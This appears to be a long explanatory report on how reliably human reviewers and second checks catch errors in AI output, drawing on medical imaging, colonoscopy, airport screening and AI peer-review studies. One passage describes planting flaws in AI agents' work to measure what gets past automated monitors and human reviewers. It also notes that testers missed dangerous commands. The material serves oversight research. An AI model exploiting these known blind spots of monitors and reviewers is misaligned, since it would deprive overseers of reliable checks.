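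After the developers' fix, two reviewers would find no errors in common about two thirds of the time, and the formula would give no estimate because it would have to divide by zero. If both reviewers noticed only the same two plausible errors, the estimate would be 2 × 2 ÷ 2 = 2, and the hospital would conclude that it had found every error.

Software engineers have long used capture–recapture to estimate how many bugs remain. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) reports that a useful estimate needs at least four inspectors. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions that allow some bugs to be harder to find than others, which should reduce the bias. But no version can reveal much about errors that nobody finds. Litvak knew about the seven errors that every AI reviewer missed in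 the psychology papers only because he had planted them.

### Do reviewers lose their skill?

Working with AI may also make reviewers worse at finding errors. If they found a fifth fewer errors, the hospital's first spot check would show an error rate of 1.8% instead of 2.2%, as though the AI had improved.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the video. Because the software ran only on some days, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of more than 27 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that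 can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This detection rate has the same weakness as the result of a spot check. It equals the share of patients who have an adenoma multiplied by the share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one, so it can fall because doctors miss more adenomas or because fewer patients have them.

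Both the patients and the workload changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors may have had less time or been more tired. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

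*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises other published objections. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent looking, and the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall. But advanced adenomas are usually larger, so less attentive doctors might still find them while missing small ones. The drop in detection also remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

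The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. In the months after the software was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before. Trials have generally found that such software raises detection, so the patients or the schedule may have differed between the two periods. Or the doctors may have become less careful on all days, with the software making up for only part of the resulting drop in detection.

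Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
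| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Without AI, neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. For experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, which is smaller than the 31% fall in Poland. For inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning over the months of the study could have hidden some loss of skill.

Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a change of habit better than a lost skill. The Norwegian study also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors may have missed more of those.

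A stable detection rate might hide more serious misses. In a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' adenoma detection without AI did not decline. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. The letter suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths. Because the study was observational, differences between the patients could also explain the gap. Either way, a clinic that tracked only its adenoma rate would not notice the difference in cancer detection.

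The Polish study was the only one in which Sánchez found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI. Experiments outside medicine can randomly assign people to use AI, but most have been short. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which people used AI for reading-comprehension problems until the researchers removed it for the last three. They solved 76% of those three, compared with 89% for people who had worked alone throughout. The AI group also skipped more problems, so some of them may have lost patience rather than ability.

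Trattner (2026) argues in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* that a proper test must come after a delay, use new material, and include a comparison group that practised without AI. The results he reviews are mixed. In one experiment, unrestricted AI help left high-school students worse at mathematics when they worked without it, but a version designed to guide them largely avoided this harm. In another, people showed no detectable loss on a decision-making task.

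Skill could decline even if nobody becomes careless. Gan and Gan simulated an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for while an automated checker helps its reviewers. With the best checker, reviewers and checker together caught 99.3% of errors, so the organisation saw no reason to pay for routine practice. When that checker failed, the reviewers caught only 21.5%. With the weakest checker, they caught 86.8% with its help and 75.0% when it failed. These numbers come from a model with assumed costs, but they show why good results with an AI's help are weak evidence of what reviewers could do without it.

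To find out, an organisation would have to test its reviewers on planted errors with the automated help switched off. American nuclear power plants already do something similar. Their reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep their active status, and they take an operating test every year.

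## Review procedures that change how people look

Testing reviewers shows how many errors they miss, but not how to help them catch more. Even with only one reviewer per output, an organisation can change when that person sees the AI's answer, or how much work it takes to object to it. Most of the evidence on such changes comes from small experiments, and some popular recommendations have not been tested directly.

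### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A radiologist who reads the draft first expects two normal kidneys before opening the scan. If the hospital hides the draft until the radiologist has recorded a finding, the radiologist has to look at the scan and decide what the band of tissue is. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes reviewers think for themselves.

Early support came from Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements. For a quarter of the meals, it left the highest-carbohydrate ingredient off the list and suggested replacing something else. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or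 click a button before seeing them.

When the AI was wrong, people who were immediately shown its suggestion chose the right ingredient 8% of the time and followed the AI 64% of the time. People using the three forcing designs chose correctly 27% of the time and followed the AI 48% of the time. However, people without AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same meals, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

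Accuracy across all meals was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). This implies people with forcing did slightly worse when the AI was right, with roughly 67% accuracy instead of 72%. They also found the forcing designs more complex, and the people who liked the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a delay.

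A more recent experiment with medical participants found no benefit. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians and 11 were more experienced. Half saw the AI's answer before they heard each sound. The others listened to the sound, recorded an answer and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

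The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its answers to be correct on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording than the sound, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who realised that the AI was now always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed a change.

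Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so participants' accuracy there was also their catch rate. Participants who judged first caught 52% of the errors, and those who saw the AI's answer first caught 65%. That gap could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 27-point disadvantage to a 2-point advantage for judging first. So the experiment provides only weak evidence that judging first does harm, but fairly good evidence that it didn't help much here.

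### Why a first judgment may not survive

The judge-first group's first answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, but participants' confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. They often recorded the right answer and then changed it to match the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the software.

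Giving in was reasonable for anyone who believed the advertised figures. Suppose a physician is 80% sure that a sound is normal, which means odds of 4 to 1, and the AI calls it abnormal. According to what the researchers had told participants, the AI gave this answer for 97% of abnormal sounds and 11% of normal ones, so its answer divides the odds by 0.97/0.11, or about 8.8:

4 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 0.45, so the sound is only about 31% likely to be normal

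Recording an answer first ensures that the physician has an opinion, but the physician still has to judge how much weight to give the AI's. The radiographers who looked at each X-ray before seeing the AI's heatmap and diagnosis also became less accurate when the AI was wrong.

The task may also explain why forcing helped in one experiment and not in the other. People choosing a replacement ingredient could accept the suggestion without studying the meal. Everyone in the heart-sound experiment had to play the recording, so judging first added less. Forcing may therefore help most when reviewers would otherwise not look at the evidence.

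The heart-sound experiment was also an unusual test. The AI got worse in the same order for everyone, within a single session, and ended up wrong every time. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, and nobody could examine the patient. The last block is harder to interpret because Schlicker and colleagues can't separate the effect of the mismatched picture from that of the AI's errors. The errors did match expectations in one sense, since "normal" looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

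Judging first has another use that the experiment didn't test. A hospital that records physicians' first answers can count how often they differ from the AI's. Suppose physicians are right 75% of the time alone and make their mistakes independently of the AI. They would disagree on 30% of the sounds with an AI that is right 90% of the time, and on 75% with an AI that is always wrong. Software could flag that increase even if the physicians didn't notice it.

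Neither use helps when the reviewer's first answer is the usual one. A radiologist who glances at the scan and records "two normal kidneys" will see the same finding in the draft.

### Planting errors to keep people looking

Airports have long used a form of seeded error, because guns and bombs are so rare in luggage that screeners could work for years without seeing one. Threat image projection inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners afterwards that they were tests. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum score under EU rules must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

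The main aim of these procedures is to counter the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested one way to do this with 102 students who looked for a T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays to every 250 and told students after each added display whether it had contained a T, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Either all or half of the added displays contained a T. Wolfe and colleagues had earlier found a similar benefit when people searched for knives and guns. In the letter experiment, false alarms stayed below 2.2%, but students took about 8% longer to decide that an ordinary display had no T, and the extra displays also took time.

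Planting errors would add more work for a hospital whose AI makes few errors. If 10 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, the hospital would have to add 100 wrong drafts to raise the share of errors to 10%, giving reviewers a tenth more drafts to read. The hospital would also have to remove every planted error before anyone relied on it to treat a patient.

The benefit depends on what the organisation plants. In a second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and Becker and colleagues varied the proportion of each among the planted targets. The more often they planted a letter, the more planting helped students find it. Eye tracking suggested that planting a target drew students' eyes towards things that looked like it, without making them inspect more of the display.

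A hospital that plants only odd errors, such as a uterus in a man's report, may train its radiologists to notice impossible anatomy but do little to help them catch a missed horseshoe kidney. It could even make them worse at catching such plausible errors. When people in an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues searched for both specific pictures and categories, they missed far more of the category targets if the specific pictures were much more common.

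Easily spotted fakes are a problem in airports. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the projected images from one airport. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for weapons projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. Among the bags, threats that were harder to see tended to look more realistic.

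Screeners at this airport detected 88% of the projected threats. That figure may overstate how well they would detect a real hidden bomb, because some of the fake images had visible flaws unrelated to bombs. Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that screeners could learn to look for these flaws instead of the weapons, but they did not measure whether this happens.

A hospital could use old cases to create plausible errors to plant in AI drafts. It could take a correct report on a patient with a horseshoe kidney and substitute the usual sentence about two normal kidneys. Nothing in the text would reveal the error. For people who check AI research, Gan and Gan suggest planting similar errors, such as a reversed sign or an inappropriate statistical test, in an analysis that somebody has already verified.

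*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends that AI companies plant flaws in their own AI agents' work and measure how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. This would measure the whole system, but it is only a proposal. No experiment seems to have tested whether planting errors in AI output helps reviewers catch more real ones.

### When objecting takes more work

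A reviewer can accept a draft with one click, but may have to work out and type the right answer to reject it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this extra work. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted. If a figure was wrong, some workers only had to mark it as incorrect, while others also had to enter the correct one.

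People who had to enter the correct figure flagged fewer errors, but they also flagged fewer correct figures, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. They were right in 68% of their judgments, compared with 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for people's characteristics. The extra work seems mainly to have made people require more evidence before objecting.

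Making it easier to object would therefore catch more errors but also cause more false alarms. That is worthwhile where a missed error has serious consequences. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could flag errors and another could correct them, but they didn't test this, and it needs more staff.

The type of error made a much larger difference. People caught 82% of errors where the AI had apparently misspelled a number, and about 77% of those where it had taken a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when the figure broke one of the rules for what counted as an answer, even though those rules were on the screen. There were only a few tables of each type, so some of the gap may come from the particular tables. But making errors easier to flag can't do much for a reviewer who doesn't understand why the figure is wrong. Lack of knowledge also caused false alarms.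 Only 21% of people accepted one correct figure that required specialist knowledge of emissions accounting.

Beck and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also raised more false alarms. But in the experiments with physicians, attitudes to AI made little difference. An employer could choose sceptical reviewers, but Beck and colleagues measured attitudes people already had, so their results don't show that telling reviewers to be sceptical would have the same effect.

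A 75-pence bonus for the most accurate 10% of people made no meaningful difference. Few could expect to win it, and many may already have been trying hard. But in the maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for each correct answer. A reliable reward for each error caught might work better than a small prize, but it could also encourage false alarms unless the employer deducted something for them.

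### Checklists, shorter sessions and warnings

A checklist could help reviewers catch plausible errors by naming something they would not otherwise look for. The item "Are the lower ends of the kidneys separate?" would prompt a radiologist to look for a band of tissue joining them. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a list helped radiologists find the breast mass, but it named an abnormality that was present. A checklist for routine use would have to cover many conditions that most patients don't have, and reviewers might stop looking for anything that isn't on it.

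Buçinca and colleagues mention checklists as a form of cognitive forcing in medicine, along with pausing before a diagnosis and asking doctors to rule out an alternative. They didn't test any of these. Patrick Hall told American Banker he thinks people can't keep up a box-checking exercise forever. A checklist may work for the first week and then become something reviewers just click through.

Making people search more systematically has mostly failed to help them find rare targets. Becker and colleagues list several attempts that did not remove the low-prevalence effect. One used an eye tracker to show people which parts of a display they had not looked at, but they didn't search more thoroughly. Another showed the two halves of each display one after the other. A third made people wait before answering. These experiments did not involve AI drafts, and a structured search could still help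 a radiologist who would otherwise leave part of a scan unexamined.

Limits on session length also haven't been tested directly with AI output. They seem most promising where reviewers get worse quickly, as Anthropic's testers did. But those testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so a limit could have helped only a little. The English mammogram readers found as many cancers at the end of a long run as at the start, so a limit might have led to more false alarms without helping them find more cancers.

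Warnings have better support. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a general warning modestly improved detection of both subtle and blatant errors, with almost no extra false alarms. A warning takes almost no effort to add, but people would probably stop reading it if it appeared on every draft. Training is harder to judge. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all taken an AI course, so we can't tell from the trial how they would have done without it.

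In the American Banker article, the consultant Leigh Coney also recommends rotating reviews between teams, appointing an "AI skeptic" each week, and bringing in outside experts who are less used to the software. Another of Coney's suggestions is to have reviewers rate their confidence before and after checking. High confidence combined with low accuracy would reveal a problem, but a company can measure accuracy only if it already knows which outputs are wrong. The article reports no tests of these procedures.

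### Hiding whether a draft came from AI

If reviewers trust a draft because an AI wrote it, an organisation could hide the draft's source. Kaiser Permanente's registration for a recent trial, *AI ECHO INSIGHT RCT for Automated Echo Reporting*, describes this kind of blinded review for about 1,200 reports on echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans of the heart. An AI, a sonographer (the specialist who performs the scan) or a cardiologist would draft each report, and a cardiologist who didn't know the source would then finalise it.

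The blinding seems to have worked, because the reviewing cardiologists could not tell the AI's drafts from those written by people (Buzby, 2026, *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*). They made substantial changes to 50.6% of the AI's drafts and 49.7% of the human ones. Finalising an AI draft took an average of 4.6 minutes, compared with 8.5 minutes for a report without AI (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster*).

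Rigved Tadwalkar, a cardiologist not involved in the trial, told Medical News Today that the second figure estimates how long it takes to write a report from scratch. Cardiologists usually start from a sonographer's draft. Reviewing those drafts took an average of 282 seconds, compared with 274 for the AI's.

The trial also doesn't show how many errors the cardiologists caught, because it had no independent measure of the right answer. As with spot checks, if an AI's errors look plausible, cardiologists could change its drafts as often as a sonographer's and still leave more mistakes in the final reports. Tadwalkar said the AI did less well at assessing aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. A draft that calls a severe case moderate would look ordinary, and the patient could wait too long for a new valve.

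An earlier trial has the same problem. Cardiovascular Business' *Cardiologists find AI to be more accurate than sonographers at interpreting echocardiograms* reports that cardiologists corrected 16.8% of the AI's initial assessments and 27.2% of the sonographers'. The cardiologists could not tell which were which, according to DAIC (2023), a trade magazine. Blinding kept them from going easier on the AI because of its label, but the AI's errors could still have been harder to notice.

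Neither trial compared blinded reviewers with reviewers who knew the source, so neither can show whether hiding the source helps people catch errors. The experiments that gave the same advice under different labels suggest it would help only a little. Hiding the source could also do harm, because a reviewer who knows an AI wrote the note for a telephone consultation has a reason to check for an invented physical examination.

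### Tested and untested procedures

| Procedure | Tested on wrong AI outputs? | Effect on errors caught | Cost in time and false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Yes, with heart sounds | 52% caught, compared with 65% when people saw the AI's answer first; possibly chance | An extra judgment on every case |
| Judging first, waiting or asking for the answer | Yes, with meals | 27% right when the AI was wrong, compared with 8% | Up to 30 seconds per case in the waiting version; perhaps more right suggestions rejected |
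| Flagging without entering the right answer | Yes, with emissions figures | More errors flagged | More false alarms, and somebody still has to make the correction |
| Small bonus for the most accurate | Yes, with emissions figures | No meaningful change | The bonus itself |
| General warning | Yes, with written answers | 32% of subtle errors caught, compared with 25% | Almost no extra false alarms |
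| Hiding the source | Only indirectly, by changing the label on wrong advice | Little or no change | Reviewers can't use what they know about the AI's typical errors |
| Planting errors | No, only with letters, knives and guns as search targets | More rare targets found, mainly those like the planted ones | Extra items to review; no clear rise in false alarms with letters |
| Training in the use of AI | No comparison with untrained reviewers | Unknown | 20 hours in the Pakistani trial |
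| Checklists | No, only recommended | Unknown | Time for each item on every case |
| Shorter sessions | No, only recommended | Unknown | More breaks or more staff |
| Rotating reviewers or appointing a sceptic | No, only recommended | Unknown | Staff time, and reviewers who know the work less well |

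## Second checks that do not share the reviewer's expectation

An organisation can add a second check instead of changing how one reviewer works. Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If they miss the same errors, together they still miss 30%.

Plausible errors push the result towards 30%, even if the two checkers never talk to each other. The hospital reviewers in the spot-check example caught 90% of odd errors and 20% of plausible ones. If half of all errors are plausible, adding more such reviewers has this effect:

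| | Odd errors missed | Plausible errors missed | All errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 80% | 45% |
| Two reviewers | 1% | 64% | 32.5% |
| Three reviewers | 0.1% | 51% | 26% |
| One reviewer and a check that catches 80% of plausible errors but no odd ones | 10% | 16% | 13% |

The check in the last row misses 60% of all errors, so on its own it is worse than a reviewer. But adding it to the first reviewer helps far more than adding two more reviewers, because it catches the errors that all the reviewers tend to miss.

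### A second human reader

Breast screening provides the best evidence on second readers. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch screening examinations. Two radiologists read each examination, neither seeing the other's decision, and the programme recalled a woman for more tests if either was suspicious. The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not. The invasive cancers that only the second reader found were more often low-grade, and some might never have caused harm.

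Over about two years, 866 cancers were detected, including those that appeared between screenings. The first readers had missed 250 of them (29%), and the second readers found 82 of those, or a third. If the second readers were as good as the first and their misses were unrelated, they should have found about 178. Both readers missed 19% of the cancers, roughly halfway between the rates expected from unrelated and identical misses. Shared expectations may not explain all of this overlap, because some of the cancers were probably invisible or absent when the women were screened.

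The benefit of double reading varies between programmes. In a Spanish programme, it found 148 cancers among 28,636 women, and single reading would have found 137 (*Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*). *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) covers 46 studies of other kinds of scan, in which second readers disagreed with 0.4% to 22% of reports. Specialists in the relevant part of the body generally changed more reports, which suggests choosing a second reader who knows something the first one doesn't.

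Seeing the first reader's decision makes a second reader less independent. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1.1 million women to compare English screening centres that hid the first reader's decision with centres that showed it. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second disagreed 39% of the time if the decision was hidden and 33% if it was visible. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, hiding the decision made almost no difference. Cancer detection was also similar in the two groups of centres, although the centres differed in other ways. In Scotland, *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than themselves.

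### Who settles a disagreement?

Many programmes send disagreements to arbitration, where a third reader or a small group makes the final decision. This prevents many false alarms, but the arbiters can also discard what an independent check found.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with Google's AI for past mammograms from 45,602 British women, and had 22 readers arbitrate. They counted every cancer discovered within 39 months, including many that the original readers had missed:

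| | Women with cancer flagged before arbitration | Recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 55.7% | 48.0% |
| One human reader and the AI | 65.4% | 49.2% |

Arbitration removed nearly all of the AI's advantage. It also reduced the share of healthy women recalled in the AI group from 11.8% to 3.2%, so the arbiters were usually right to overrule a flag. But they overruled the AI for 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. In the 84 of these cases where Warren and colleagues knew the tumour's location, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 and only the cancer in 24. Those 24 mammograms presumably looked normal enough to the arbiters, as they had to the original readers. Using the AI also increased the number of arbitrations by 53%, though it reduced total reading time.

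A Scottish breast screening service added AI as an extra check on its human readers. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, report that readers saw the AI's result only after two people had read the mammogram and any disagreement had been settled by arbitration. Among 10,889 women, the AI flagged 1,345 whom the readers had not recalled. Readers looked at these mammograms again and recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer, in addition to the 106 cancers already found. Most of the extra reviews took no more than 30 seconds. Four of the 11 cancers had already been through arbitration, so a late, independent flag can sometimes change readers' minds.

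### A different AI model

A second AI is cheaper than a second radiologist, but AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote discards a correct answer if only one model gives it, so it may be better to have a person check the cases where models disagree, although this creates more work.

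Better models don't solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that a model was more likely to accept another model's wrong answer if the two tended to give similar answers. A hospital should therefore choose a checker from a different developer than the model that drafts its reports, and measure how often the two models make the same mistakes.

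In the test where Litvak planted 100 errors in psychology papers, the best of 11 AI systems caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. Running the same model three times did not uncover more errors, but combining different models did. If the systems' misses had been unrelated, only about one error in 6,500 would have been missed by all 11. They all missed seven of the 100, which were the omissions mentioned earlier.

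Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, then tested 12 AI reviewers. The highest detection rates were 70.6% in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. Skepthical, which the researchers built themselves, did best in astrophysics. It combines models from three companies with software that checks calculations.

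A second check has to be good at finding errors as well as independent of the first. When Skepthical and Claude Code, another of the 12 reviewers, checked the numbers in the astrophysics papers, they missed the same errors barely more often than chance would predict. They caught 80% and 91% of these errors respectively, so together they would miss only about 2%. Their misses were equally unrelated for errors in how a paper described its sources, but they caught only 47% and 27% of those, so together they would still miss about 40%.

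The results also suggest that AI reviewers catch plausible errors less often, at least in one category. The mildest errors in that category were typos, and the more capable reviewers caught 54% of them in astrophysics and 71% in machine learning. They caught only 41% and 45% of the errors at the next level of severity, which included results that did not fit the described methods. Those errors are more serious than typos but look less odd, so seriousness can't explain the gap. But each figure covers only 15 papers.

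### AI proofreaders for radiology reports

Some studies find that language models proofread radiology reports about as well as people do. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Gertz and colleagues with 200 reports, in which GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the planted errors. Senior radiologists caught 89.3%, and less senior doctors 80.0%.

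Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, tested Qwen3, a model from Alibaba, and three radiologists on 335 real errors from a Chinese hospital. Qwen3 found and correctly classified 96% of the errors, while the radiologists managed 45% to 67%. The radiologists may have noticed some errors but put them in the wrong category, which counted as misses. Two senior radiologists had decided what was an error by reading the text, so any mistake that neither noticed counted as correct.

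*GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. Two older models with basic instructions checked 1,024 reports that each contained one planted error. GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of the errors and Llama 3.3 54.0%. GPT-4.1 caught about 78% of inappropriate recommendations but only about 41% of physical impossibilities, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. The test included no correct reports, so it couldn't measure how often the models raised false alarms.

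The type of error probably explains part of the difference. Many of the errors in the Chinese reports were typing mistakes or contradictions between two passages, which a model can find by comparing text. Recognising an impossible finding, such as "metal calcifications", requires knowledge of the body. Radiologists should spot that error at once, so a person and an AI might complement each other. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues did not test people, however.

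False alarms are a bigger problem in routine use because most reports are correct. In one study that Yi and colleagues describe, only 6.3% of an AI proofreader's flags were right. Adding separate steps to extract the relevant text and verify each flag raised that share to 15.9%, still about five false alarms for every real error.

### Going back to the scan

A proofreader that checks only the text can't detect when a coherent report doesn't match the image. "Two kidneys of normal size and position" contradicts nothing else in the draft. Wang and colleagues had also removed patients' sex from the reports for privacy, so their checker might not even have flagged a uterus in a man's report.

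A second AI could compare the scan with the draft, but it may share the drafting model's expectation. A measurement is more likely to be independent. For example, software that outlines organs could test whether the two kidneys touch at their lower ends. It would first need testing on known horseshoe kidneys, because it has also learned mostly from normal anatomy. Similarly, a scale under the pot could check the kitchen robot's assumption that the pot is empty.

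Zubeldia and colleagues found that going back to the evidence helped more on astrophysics papers than on machine-learning papers. Skepthical, which has to fetch and read the sources a paper cites, caught 46.7% of the errors about sources in the astrophysics papers. No other reviewer caught more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have fetched the sources too, but it never did. Skepthical had no such advantage on machine-learning papers, perhaps because the other models had already learned that literature better.

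People don't reliably check the data either. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), novices made charts with an AI and tried to verify the data only three times in 60 sessions. The paper recommends showing a second view calculated separately from the same data, and warns that two views that share an intermediate result can agree and both be wrong. A hospital that wants a data check should therefore make it compulsory and start it from the scan, not from the draft.

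### Are planted errors too easy?

Most of these catch rates come from planted errors, which may be easier to find than natural ones. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models caught nearly every error, and he had to delete key passages to make the test harder. Nobody knows how closely the final set resembles the errors psychologists make. Yi and colleagues describe a checker for left–right mix-ups that did much worse on real reports than on artificial ones.

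A hospital can also plant only the mistakes it knows about, so it needs random audits to look for others.

In a random audit, the hospital picks drafts at random and has a radiologist write a new report on each scan without seeing the draft. Every other check relies on something to direct attention, such as an odd sentence or an AI's flag. Random selection gives an ordinary-looking draft the same chance of a full examination as a strange one.

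### A review plan for AI-drafted CT reports

Suppose a hospital has the same 1,000 drafts as in the earlier examples, with 20 errors among 50 odd drafts and 20 among 950 typical ones. It could divide about 89 hours of radiologists' time like this:

| Check | Drafts | Time for each | Hours | Share of effort | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close reading of odd drafts | 50 | 19 minutes | 16 | 18% | Nearly all 20 |
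| Data check of typical drafts | 950 | 4 minutes | 63 | 71% | 16 of 20 |
| Random audits after the other checks | 30 | 20 minutes | 10 | 11% | Usually none |

This plan is an illustration and has not been tested. As in the earlier calculation, it gives each odd draft the most time because odd drafts are wrong most often, but there are only 50 of them.

The data check gets most of the hours because half of the errors are in typical drafts, where reading the text reveals little. Separate measuring software chooses a few slices, and the radiologist answers questions about them, such as "Are the lower ends of the kidneys separate?", before seeing the draft. Software then compares the draft with these answers and with the patient's sex and past operations. The questions should cover conditions that matter for treatment and that the AI is known to miss.

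If the radiologist's answer differs from the draft, a second radiologist looks at the slice. Anyone who overrules the objection has to record what the slice shows, so the hospital can later check whether its arbiters are discarding correct findings. The table does not include the time these disputes take.

The figure of 16 errors is based on the assumption that looking at the right slices cuts the average time to find a plausible error from ten minutes to 2.5. If it doesn't, the data check catches only about seven, which is about as many as ordinary reading would catch in the same hours. The hospital therefore needs to find out whether the assumption holds.

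The random audits test whether the data check works. They catch almost no errors in a single batch, so catching errors alone wouldn't justify the ten hours they take. After 20 batches, the hospital will have audited 600 drafts and should have found about three errors if the data check works as assumed, or about eight if it doesn't. Chance could still hide that difference, so the hospital should also test the check on old scans of horseshoe kidneys.

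An audit can also reveal a mistake that none of the questions cover. The hospital can then add a question about it and, to keep the check at four minutes, drop one that has never exposed an error.
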